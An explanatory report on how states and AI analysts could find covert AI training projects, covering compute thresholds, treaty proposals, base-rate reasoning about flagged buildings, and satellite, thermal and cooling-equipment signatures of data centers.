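# Using advanced AI for intelligence collection against covert AI training projects

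## What is a covert AI training project, and why would anyone look for one?

A covert AI training project is one whose owners deliberately hide its existence, size or purpose from other states or from a body that monitors AI development. The owner could be a government, or a company acting with or without its government's knowledge. A state might run a secret data center, disclose the data center but understate the number of chips inside, or disclose the chips but lie about the work they do. Ordinary commercial secrecy does not count, because companies routinely keep the details of their training runs from competitors without hiding the runs from governments.

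Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, thought that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that this could change once governments understood the stakes. In their view, the stakes come from superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every cognitive task. Some researchers fear that such a system would escape human control, and some strategists fear that whoever built it first would dominate everyone else. A government that slowed its own work for either reason would want to know whether its rivals had slowed too. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A government that fears falling behind also has reason to look, with or without an agreement.

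Intelligence agencies would do most of the searching, and they already collect more images, records and messages than their staff can review. An AI analyst, meaning an advanced AI system that searches, combines and interprets intelligence data, could do part of that work. What it could find depends on which signs of its activity a training project cannot hide.

### What a training run needs

Training a model means doing an enormous amount of arithmetic on text, images or other data, and adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at each step. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP.

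Developers do this arithmetic on specialized AI chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Analysts usually count chips in "H100-equivalents", comparing each chip's speed with that of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. The chips in one run exchange results constantly, so developers normally put them on one site and join them with very fast cables. Distributed training, which spreads a single run over several sites linked by a network, is possible but harder to do well.

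Nearly all the electricity the chips consume turns into heat, so a large site needs a high-capacity power connection and a lot of cooling equipment. Both can leave a signature, an observable trace that sets one kind of facility apart from others. Data leaves a much smaller signature because a training set fits on ordinary storage drives. The workforce is also relatively small. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, and the DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 199 authors. Only computing power is both indispensable and bulky, which makes it one of the most promising places to check on developers, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

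A covert training project's physical size and speed both depend on how many chips it uses. If each of N chips does r useful operations per second, a run of C FLOP takes C ÷ (N × r) seconds. Scher and colleagues assume a low-precision number format and chips that are busy half the time, which gives r ≈ 10^15 for an H100. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Server space, at minimum | Cost of chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
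|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1–0.15 MW | 3–4 racks, one small room | $3 million | about 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | about 30 racks, 100 m² | $30 million | about 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | about 300 racks, 1,000 m² | $300 million | just over a day |
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | about 3,000 racks, 10,000 m² | $3 billion | about 3 hours |

These figures are rough calculations, not measurements of real sites. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts, but the server, network and cooling bring the total to between 1 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip, about the average draw of an American household. The space column is based on 32 chips per rack and 3 square meters per rack, including the aisles. Transformers, chillers and backup generators take up more ground outside. The cost column scales up Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so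 they could provide the same computing power with a smaller power connection. The times are calculated as if a run speeds up in exact proportion to the number of chips, but real runs speed up slightly less than that.

The last column matters most for anyone setting a legal threshold. A room of 100 chips can pass 10^24 FLOP within a few months. A run a hundred times larger, at 10^26 FLOP, would take 10,000 chips about four months, and whoever is hiding it would need a building with the electricity supply of a small town.

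A determined state could afford a large AI training project, but hiding it would be harder. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* converts the peak yearly cost of the wartime atomic bomb program, 0.4% of American GDP, into about $122 billion today, which would buy roughly 2.7 million H100s at the price-performance it gives. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They base these estimates on judgment rather than a trial search.

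The size of project worth worrying about also shrinks over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falling by a factor of three each year. If the trend continued, a result that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four, moving it from the easy end of their range to the hard end. This is their main argument for restricting research on better training methods as well as chips.

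### How one state watches another

Intelligence agencies classify information by how they collect it. For a 10,000-chip site under construction, a satellite photograph of rows of cooling units on the roof would be imagery intelligence. An intercepted message about a late delivery of network switches would be signals intelligence, which covers communications and other electronic emissions. An electrician who talks or an engineer who defects would provide human intelligence, and records of payments to a chip dealer through a shell company would be financial intelligence. Agencies also directly measure physical emissions, such as waste heat, vibration or electromagnetic noise, and treat this as a separate discipline.

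In arms control, the part of this work that a state can do from outside, without the other side's consent, is called "national technical means". In their draft, Scher and colleagues define the term to include satellites, aircraft, cyber operations, interception and other remote sensing. Several nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, from SALT I in 1972 to START I in 1991, barred each side from interfering with the other's technical means.

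Unlike intelligence collection, inspections require the host to let inspectors in. Inspectors can count chips and read serial numbers, which no satellite can do, but routine inspections cover only declared data centers, meaning those whose owners have reported them to the monitoring body. For undeclared sites, treaty drafters rely on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places the host never listed. Inspectors need intelligence to know which of these places to visit.

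### Three proposals that depend on finding hidden projects

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, have written a full treaty text. It relies on compute thresholds, amounts of computing above which an agreement forbids, licenses or monitors training. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Developers could carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only with the written approval of American and Chinese inspectors on site. Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility, and governments would have 120 days to locate and register them all. The limit is 16 because, by the formula above, that many chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. No one claims that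 satellites suffice for clusters anywhere near that small, so the draft also relies on sales records, domestic police, whistleblowers and foreign intelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

The second proposal is a story, *AI 2040*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A". In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, a course the group recommends but does not predict. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text, outlines the mechanics in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through electricity use and customer records, and move nearly all of them into data centers that each side's auditors may enter. They then raise a shared limit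 on AI capability. The AI Futures Project estimates that 98.5% of existing chips could be located. The rest help set the timetable, because the plan has to finish before a project running on hidden chips could catch up.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that does not rely on a treaty. It argues that a state bidding for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, at first through covert interference and cyberattacks, and in the extreme by striking data centers. This expectation is supposed to deter the bid, roughly as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters an attack. Rivals could miss some small clusters, but they would need to find the large projects early enough to act, without declarations or inspectors to help them, because a project that stayed hidden until it succeeded would avoid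 sabotage.

### Where diplomacy stood at the end of 2026

No government has adopted any of these plans. As of early December 2026, no binding international limit on AI training was in force, and neither the United States nor China had announced anything that would create one. Some laws require developers to assess and report on large training runs, but they do not cap the runs' size. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk.

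In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Neither item covers limits on computing or searches for undeclared sites.

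Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement contained the agreement. Neither government explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Around the time of the meeting, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Disputes over American export controls on AI chips continued. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

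*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concludes that workable approaches exist for verifying some international AI agreements, and that investing now would reduce the costs and security concerns that stand in the way of later ones. Diplomacy lags behind this research, so for now any search for a covert project would be one state spying on another, and no treaty would oblige the accused state to answer.

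### Finding, identifying and proving

People often use "detection" to mean three different tasks that require different evidence. Suppose a company in an industrial park builds a windowless hall with a new 12-megawatt power connection.

To find the site, an agency must pick that hall out from the many thousands of warehouses, factories and server buildings that resemble it. It can fail by overlooking the hall, or by raising more false alarms (innocent buildings or people flagged as suspicious) than anyone has time to check.

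Establishing what the site does is a separate problem. Twelve megawatts could feed a cryptocurrency mine, an ordinary cloud provider or about 10,000 AI chips. Even confirming that the site holds AI chips would not show that it is training models, because companies use the same hardware to train new models and to run existing ones for customers (inference). All three proposals leave room for inference. Scher and colleagues treat telling training from inference as the starting point of chip monitoring, and they think inspectors using present technology probably need continuing physical access to the machines to do it reliably.

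Proving to others that a covert project exists means persuading people who did not collect the evidence and may distrust those who did. An agency might know what happens in a data hall because a technician there is an informant, but be unable to say so without exposing him. The accused government can also offer a plausible innocent explanation or claim that images are fake. The amount of proof needed depends on the planned response. A treaty body that wants to impose sanctions must show its members evidence they can examine. A state planning secret sabotage can act on its own conviction, but if it is wrong, no outsider will have had the chance to correct it.

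## What could an AI analyst add to existing intelligence work?

An intelligence archive could already hold a photograph of a hidden data center that nobody has had time to examine. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) interprets satellite and aerial images. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said its cloud archive held more than 290 petabytes, or 290 million gigabytes (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). (GEOINT is intelligence from images and maps.) An AI analyst could help with this volume of material in four ways, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

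### Four ways to get more out of the same data

An AI analyst could search everything instead of a sample. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings with enough space and power to hold 10,000 AI chips. (This number and those in the worked examples below are illustrative.) An agency that examines a tenth of them, with no other lead, has a one-in-ten chance of looking at the building that holds the covert project. Software could check an image of every building for features such as cooling equipment, score each building and pass the highest scorers to people. Without software, people would need about 16,700 hours for one pass at ten minutes per building. That is a year's work for eight analysts, which a large agency could afford. Repeating the pass every week would take more than 400 analysts, so automation matters much more when the search has to be repeated often.

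An AI analyst could also combine weak clues from different kinds of data. It first has to work out which records refer to the same place, such as a building permit in one company's name and a power contract in another's. Then it has to estimate each clue's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record is if the building holds a covert project than if it does not. A clue with a ratio of 3 is close to worthless alone. But the ratios of independent clues multiply, so eleven clues at 3 each have a combined ratio of about 177,000, enough to outweigh starting odds of one in 100,000.

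MizarVision, a Shanghai company that uses AI to scan commercial satellite images, provides a public example. According to FlightGlobal, in late February 2026 it combined images with flight-tracking software to follow a US Navy patrol plane from Bahrain to a part of the Arabian Sea where an American aircraft carrier was operating. The company concluded that the plane was probably protecting the carrier. A person rather than the AI may well have drawn that conclusion, and a carrier is much easier to find than a data hall.

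A third possibility is to watch the same places continuously. Software would record what each site normally looks like, flag any change, and request a new image. It would ignore a steel mill that has always run hot but flag a warehouse that began to run hot in March. Poulson's *The next year of AI target analysis* reports that at a panel in January 2025, Steven Sloss, who managed Anthropic's products for government customers, raised the hypothetical of agencies going from seeing a tank three times a year to following it "from factory to field". That would require enough satellites to pass over often enough.

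The last way, generating and testing rival explanations, is closest to what a senior analyst does. For the windowless hall with the new 12-megawatt connection, an AI analyst would list the innocent explanations, such as a cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary cloud provider, and work out which observations would tell them apart. A mine needs little network capacity, and its owner can switch it off when electricity gets expensive, so a heavy fiber connection and a steady load would count against a mine. A cloud provider could have both, so the AI analyst would have to find another way to check for one, either in data the agency already holds or by requesting new collection.

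Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described a version of this method for human analysts, called "analysis of competing hypotheses". It is slow, and an agency is unlikely to spend weeks applying it to every unusual warehouse. An AI analyst might be able to apply it to hundreds. However, a language model can write a plausible story about almost any building, and a hurried reader may assume the story has been tested.

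### What agencies say they do with AI

Agencies describe the first of these uses as routine. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence, and two related systems now carry the name. NGA runs NGA Maven, which uses computer vision to pick out objects in images. The Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, brings sensor and intelligence feeds together on one screen, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Whitworth counted 20,000 active users of NGA Maven in May 2025, more than four times as many as in March 2024, and said his agency received "millions of detects" a day, meaning objects the software had marked.

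People still look at much of the output. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, who oversees NGA's operations, said in June 2026 that computer vision first helps analysts decide which images to open, and the analysts then work out what the images mean (MeriTalk, *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*). But by June 2025 the agency was also sending out some reports without human involvement, labeled "machine-generated GEOINT", according to Breaking Defense.

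The best public example of combining different kinds of data is an NGA tool that tracks the state of port facilities. It uses commercial images, shipping notices, maritime periodicals and port websites, and Whitworth said it had cut data preparation time by 90 percent. Tracking the construction of a data center would be similar work, except that port operators generally want ships to know what they have built, while a covert project would try to hide it.

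An AI analyst can't combine two clues if it has access to only one of them, and joining secret data is harder, partly for mundane reasons. When Poulson asked why NGA had been slow to integrate Maven, which the Pentagon had handed over in 2023, an NGA official answered that the original system ran on the government's Secret network, while his agency worked mainly on a separate Top Secret one. The CIA has a related problem with its own files. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, its director, John Ratcliffe (2026), announced a "data sprint" to standardize the agency's data and integrate its holdings.

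Agencies have also begun to automate some continuous monitoring. Whitworth (2025) told Congress in *2025 HASC Testimony on National Security Space Programs* that NGA uses models to correlate and predict activity and to prompt new collection. A commercial service NGA buys located more than 2,400 vessels of interest in the South China Sea between July and November 2024. NGA also buys unclassified monitoring of foreign economies, which is closer to searching for industrial sites than tracking ships is. NGA's commercial chief said that 85 to 90 percent of the contracts awarded so far in that program use some form of AI, according to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*.

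Agencies promise much less from AI in testing explanations. CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report produced with no human involvement. Neither account gives the report's subject or accuracy. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

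Ellis also said that the CIA had doubled its reporting on foreign technology, which can include semiconductors, cloud computing and infrastructure. A search for covert AI projects would fit this category, although he did not mention one.

America's allies have adopted some of the same tools. NATO acquired Maven in March 2025, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026), which also reports that the Pentagon's 2027 allocation for Maven is $2.3 billion. Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI by 2024, according to Semafor.

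### What the published figures measure

Most of the agencies' figures measure speed or staffing. Whitworth said that an Army team of 20 people using Maven had matched or beaten a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war, a unit long considered the benchmark for efficiency. He told Congress that Maven had shortened targeting workflows by as much as 80 percent. NGA's map-making software produced 7,500 maps of Latin America in under eight weeks, a job he said would once have taken seven and a half years.

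Accuracy figures are scarcer. Whitworth reported 35 percent fewer data-entry errors from a tool that sorts maritime safety messages. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with models that "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". The agency is describing its own product, and the comparison is vague without error rates for people and the software on the same images.

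Even if the claim is right, it may not carry over to covert data centers. Maven's models look for military objects such as vehicles, and the agency can train and test them on large numbers of labeled examples. Nobody has a comparable set of examples of covert AI training sites. A tester would have to substitute ordinary data centers, which their owners made no effort to disguise.

To show with 95% confidence that a screen finds at least 95% of the sites it should, a tester needs about 59 known sites, and the screen must find all of them. To show with the same confidence that it wrongly flags no more than 0.1% of innocent buildings, the tester needs about 3,000 innocent buildings, and the screen must flag none of them. Both tests are feasible, but even a perfect score on the first would not show how well the screen works against an owner who is trying to defeat it.

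Researchers outside intelligence agencies test AI models on forecasting, on working out where a photograph was taken, and on research tasks that take people hours or longer. All of these skills would help an AI analyst, but high scores would be indirect evidence of how well it would do the job, because the testers know the answers or will learn them by a fixed date. An agency may never learn whether a data hall it flagged was used to train a model, so its analysts and software would not get the feedback that improves forecasters.

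Current AI systems can sort large volumes of images and text faster than people, and agencies trust them enough to build daily work around them. The idea that a more capable AI analyst could investigate a single building from the first faint clue to a well-tested conclusion is still an assumption. It may be correct, but the figures agencies have released are not evidence for or against it.

### Why most flagged buildings would be innocent

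Return to the 100,000 buildings, and suppose that exactly one of them hides a covert project. An image screen flags 95% of covert sites and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones, which would be very good performance. Among the 99,999 innocent buildings it raises about 100 false alarms. It also has a 95% chance of flagging the real site. The chance that any particular flagged building is the real one is therefore

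0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 100) ≈ 1%.

The 95% is the chance that a covert site gets flagged. An agency that has just received a flag needs to know the chance that the flagged site is covert, which depends heavily on how rare covert sites are. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

A screen like this would still be very useful because it would cut 100,000 buildings to about 100. An agency could order better images of each one or assign an analyst to it, but it could not accuse the owners of all 100, let alone sabotage the buildings.

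More evidence can raise the 1%. The rule for combining evidence is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of clue 1 × likelihood ratio of clue 2.

The starting odds are 1 to 99,999. The screen's likelihood ratio is 95% ÷ 0.1% = 950, which brings the odds to about 0.0095 to 1, the same 1% as before. A second, independent clue with a likelihood ratio of 100, such as a purchasing pattern that appears at 95% of covert sites and 0.95% of innocent ones, would raise the odds to 0.95 to 1, or about 49%. Roughly one of the 100 false alarms would show the same pattern, so the agency would be left choosing between one innocent site and, most probably, the real one. A third, equally strong independent clue would raise the probability to about 99%.

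All of this assumes that a hidden site exists. If the agency thought beforehand that there was only a 10% chance of one, the same two clues would put the probability that a flagged building is the site at about 9% instead of 49%. Analysts cannot properly weigh clues about a single building without some estimate of how likely the state is to be hiding anything.

### When two clues share a cause

The multiplication works only if the clues are independent, meaning that innocent buildings with the first clue are no more likely than other innocent buildings to have the second. Real clues often aren't independent. Suppose the image screen responds to heavy cooling equipment, and the second clue is a large electricity contract. Only 0.95% of all innocent buildings have such a contract, but many of the 100 false alarms would be cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centers, which have heavy cooling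 because they use a lot of electricity. If half of the false alarms have large contracts, the second clue removes only the other half.

The table shows how quickly the value of the second clue disappears. In every row, 95% of covert sites show it.

| Share of the 100 false alarms that also show the second clue | Real likelihood ratio of the second clue | False alarms left | Chance that a remaining building is the real one |
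|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95% (independent) | 100 | about 1 | 49% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 10 | 8% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 95% | 1 | 95 | 1% |

An analyst who treated the third row as the first would report 49% when the right answer was 2%. To avoid this mistake, the analyst has to measure how common the second clue is among buildings that already show the first clue. This is more work than looking up how common the second clue is in general, and when the data are secret, there may be too few cases to measure.

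Ten copies of one model that examine the same image do not give ten independent judgments, because they share training and will tend to make the same mistakes. Two intelligence reports that trace back to one informant are not independent either, and an AI analyst that reads only the finished reports could easily count that informant's account twice.

Continuous monitoring is prone to both random and persistent false alarms. If the screen's errors are random, caused by clouds or odd shadows, each weekly pass could flag any innocent building. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per pass, about 5,000 of the 100,000 buildings would be flagged at least once in a year. An agency can reduce these false alarms by acting only when a building is flagged several weeks in a row. That doesn't help with a cryptocurrency mine that looks like an AI data center every week, because the same resemblance causes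 every flag.

### What no analysis can recover

*AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst who writes in the CIA's journal under the pen name Martin, divides an intelligence service's work into collecting information and making sense of it. The four mechanisms mostly improve the second job. They can help with collection by suggesting where to point a satellite, but collection still requires a satellite, an intercept or an informant in the right place.

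The managers of a covert project can also move their activity away from sensors. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, predicts that old methods such as dead drops (leaving material in a hidden spot for someone to collect) will become relevant again as AI makes electronic communication less secure. The article is about CIA officers, but a covert project could use couriers too. If a courier delivers an instruction by hand and the recipient burns it, there is no record for an AI analyst to find, however capable it is.

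Gaps in collection limit how well the search can work. Suppose that 30% of the 100,000 buildings have no usable image, perhaps because the equipment that would reveal their purpose is underground. If the covert site is equally likely to be any of the buildings, the screen's chance of flagging it falls from 95% to about 67%. A perfect AI analyst working from the same images would raise that only to 70%.

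Gaps in imagery also affect how much an agency can conclude from finding nothing. When the agency has good images of a building, the absence of a flag cuts the odds that the building is the covert site by a factor of about 20, but without images the odds barely change. An AI analyst that reported "no sign of a covert project" without separating these cases would give false reassurance about the places where a careful state would be most likely to build.

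## What do satellites reveal about an AI data center?

Satellites can photograph the cleared land, building, electrical substation, backup generators and cooling equipment that a large group of chips needs, but not the chips themselves, which are under a roof. These features usually appear in roughly that order over a year or more, and the site gives off heat once the machines run. A searcher who misses a site at one stage may catch it at the next, but the early stages look like any other construction.

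### From cleared land to a finished hall

Free satellite images are good enough to show land clearing. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, and each pixel covers 10 by 10 meters. A hall for 10,000 chips, at roughly 2,000 square meters, fills about 20 pixels. An analyst would notice a change there but could not identify what it was.

In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov used satellite images to measure the difference in greenness between 42 large U.S. data center sites and the land around them each year from 2017 to 2026. He counted a construction event when a site's difference fell more than three standard deviations below its average for the first three years. At Hyperion, a data center Meta is building on Louisiana farmland, the greenness index stayed within about 0.15 of its surroundings until 2023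 and was 0.43 below them by 2025.

Nineteen of the 42 sites showed such a drop. The other 23 did not, probably because construction had started before 2017 or the land was already bare or paved. Janosov knew where every site was and drew its outline by hand, so his count does not measure how well an analyst would find sites without knowing their locations. New shopping centers and warehouses would cause the same drop.

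The building shell is a little more informative. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the visible construction steps as foundations, steel frame, roof and cladding, followed by cooling and electrical equipment. A finished data hall typically has a large, flat, pale roof, as does a warehouse, but a warehouse has trucks and loading areas along its edges and little other equipment. Before the roof goes on, an analyst may be able to see from the foundations how many rows of server racks the owner has planned, which no later image will show.

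The federation, a nonprofit that also publishes analyses of nuclear sites, followed one building through these steps. Khazna, a Middle Eastern data center company, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed soil. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows parts of the building still without foundations, and the steel seems to have been only nearing completion in August. The federation's analyst acknowledged that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". Khazna's target also changed, from operation in the third quarter of 2025 to completion of a first phase in December 2026.

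An image of Ajman from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units that could have belonged to any project. The case is good evidence that satellites can check an owner's claims about a known site, but weaker evidence that they could have found the site without those claims.

Satellites have plenty of time to photograph the largest sites during construction. Gigawatt-scale projects take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). A hall for 10,000 chips needs about a hundredth as much power and could be built faster. An owner who moves chips into an existing building skips most of the visible stages of construction.

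### Substations, generators and fans

What gives a data center away is the equipment outside it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together set a modern AI data center apart from warehouses and factories:

- A substation, which steps down high-voltage power from the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on top. In China it is often inside a rectangular building, so only the cables show.
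- Backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in rows of long boxes beside the hall. They have no fans on top, unlike cooling units, but their exhaust stacks may be visible.
- Cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans. Cooling towers, which evaporate water, have a few much larger ones.

No single item is conclusive. Many factories have substations, and hospitals have generators. A substation next to a hall may also serve a neighbor.

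The federation's second case, the Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how an analyst can use this equipment to estimate the power supply of a site that is already known. Elon Musk's company xAI built it to train AI models, and it had about 200,000 chips. Images show three substations. The local utility had published capacities of 8 and 150 megawatts for two of them. The third was about as large as the 150-megawatt one, so the analyst inferred that it would also supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's announced plans.

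Gas turbines at Colossus were also easy to count. The federation reports that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from an airplane showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Anyone could compare the photographs with the permits, but a covert project would have no public permit to check against.

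### What each type of sensor can see

Most of this work uses optical images, which record reflected sunlight. Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that surfaces give off, and radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes.

| Sensor | Resolution | What it shows | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical, free (Sentinel-2) | 10 m | Land clearing, large buildings | Cloud, smoke, darkness, roofs |
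| Optical, commercial | 30–50 cm | Substations, generators, cooling units, sometimes single fans | Cloud, smoke, darkness, roofs |
| Thermal infrared, commercial | 3.5 m at best | Which chillers and transformers are warm | Cloud, roofs |
| Radar, commercial | about 50 cm or finer | Structures and changes between passes | Roofs; gives no temperatures |
| Drones and aircraft | a few centimeters | The same as optical and thermal, also from the side | Closed airspace, weather, roofs |

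An analyst needs images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better to recognize the equipment, and 30 centimeters or better to count the fans on an air-cooled chiller. At 30 centimeters, a fan just under a meter wide is about three pixels across. The federation puts commercial prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Photographing all of China once would cost about $140 million even at the lowest price, so outside researchers buy images of places they already suspect. Governments with their own satellites don't pay these prices, but they also have other targets to photograph.

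The last signature is heat from running machines, which thermal sensors can detect. A hall with 10,000 chips gives off about 10 megawatts. Spread over 2,000 square meters, that is 5 kilowatts per square meter, five times the strength of noon sunlight. For this reason, Akash Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), consider infrared particularly promising for finding concealed data centers. But most of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapor, and thermal cameras work at wavelengths to which air is nearly transparent, so they mainly record warm metal and roofs.

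The American Landsat satellites provide free thermal images, but each pixel is about 100 meters wide. The hall would fill a fifth of one pixel, so its heat would be mixed with that of the ground around it. In an image with 3.5-meter pixels, the hall would fill about 160 of them.

SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal images, released one at that resolution in December 2025. It shows a large site in Rockdale, Texas, where some chillers, transformers and electrical yards were warm and others were not. SatVu concluded that it could tell which parts of the campus were active and which were dormant. This is plausible, but SatVu has a product to sell, and the release gives no date for the image and no comparison with the site's own records. The site is also a bitcoin mine, which SatVu presented as an example of the growth of AI, cloud and cryptocurrency computing. Warm chillers don't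 show which of the three a site is used for.

Heat helps to tell a finished building from a working one. SynMax, another company that sells monitoring, flew a drone over a data center campus in Vineland in March 2026. One 50-megawatt unit had all its rooftop cooling equipment in place, and its reported start date was October 2025. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* concludes from the thermal images that the unit was not yet operating.

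*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, 2025) suggests tracking a site's temperature over a day. An office cools at night, while a data center may stay within a narrow range because its chips run constantly. Testing this takes several satellite passes a day. SatVu launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, only in March 2026. The company has said that a future constellation could pass over a site up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK. Even then, a steady temperature would also fit a bitcoin mine, a cold store or a chemical plant.

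Radar works at night and through cloud, which makes it useful over places where optical satellites rarely get a clear view. It could track a building's construction from foundations to roof and pick out transformers and generators, whose metal edges return strong echoes. Software already recognizes some objects in radar images. *AI tool accelerates SAR image analysis with automated object detection* (Oxford, 2025) reports that the satellite company ICEYE and its partner SATIM claim over 90 percent accuracy for ships, aircraft and vehicles, but the list does not include data centers. The federation lists both radar and thermal images of data centers as subjects for future research.

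### Estimating power from the size of the fans

Once an analyst has found a data center, the cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how many chips are inside, since their electricity ends up as heat. Epoch AI has published the most detailed version of this method. It fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and the model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, floor space, and number and width of fans. The rest is arithmetic:

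IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the most power the servers and network equipment can draw. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

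If an image of the windowless hall with the new 12-megawatt connection shows eight chillers, each able to remove 1.25 megawatts of heat according to the model, together they can remove 10 megawatts. With an assumed cooling overhead of 1.2, the IT power would be about 8.3 megawatts and the total about 11.7, which fits the connection.

According to the manufacturers' specifications, a unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the owner runs it. No image shows operating details such as fan speed. The hall's IT power could therefore be between 4.2 and 16.7 megawatts.

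In practice Epoch AI has done better. Its estimates were close in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. One was a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers of two fans each, where the model gave 210.5 megawatts and the water flow in a permit document implies about 212. Where Epoch AI had only another reference value for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data, so these figures probably overstate the model's accuracy a little. Its additional analysis suggests that an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true capacity about 80% of the time.

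These error ranges assume that the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. It noticed the mistake because that was far too much for a building of that size, but a smaller mistake of the same kind would be harder to spot.

Estimating computing capacity from power adds another error, because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI's database lists Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 818,000 H100s, or 1.27 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. It lists Colossus 2, also in Memphis, at 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.85 kilowatts each. At those two ratios, the hall's 8.3 megawatts would power 6,600 or 9,800 H100-equivalents. Including the worst-case error in the cooling model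 widens the range to about 3,300 to 19,600.

Epoch AI narrows this range by using what it knows about the owner's purchases to infer which chips a site probably has. An agency looking at an unidentified hall would lack this information unless it could trace the chips by other means.

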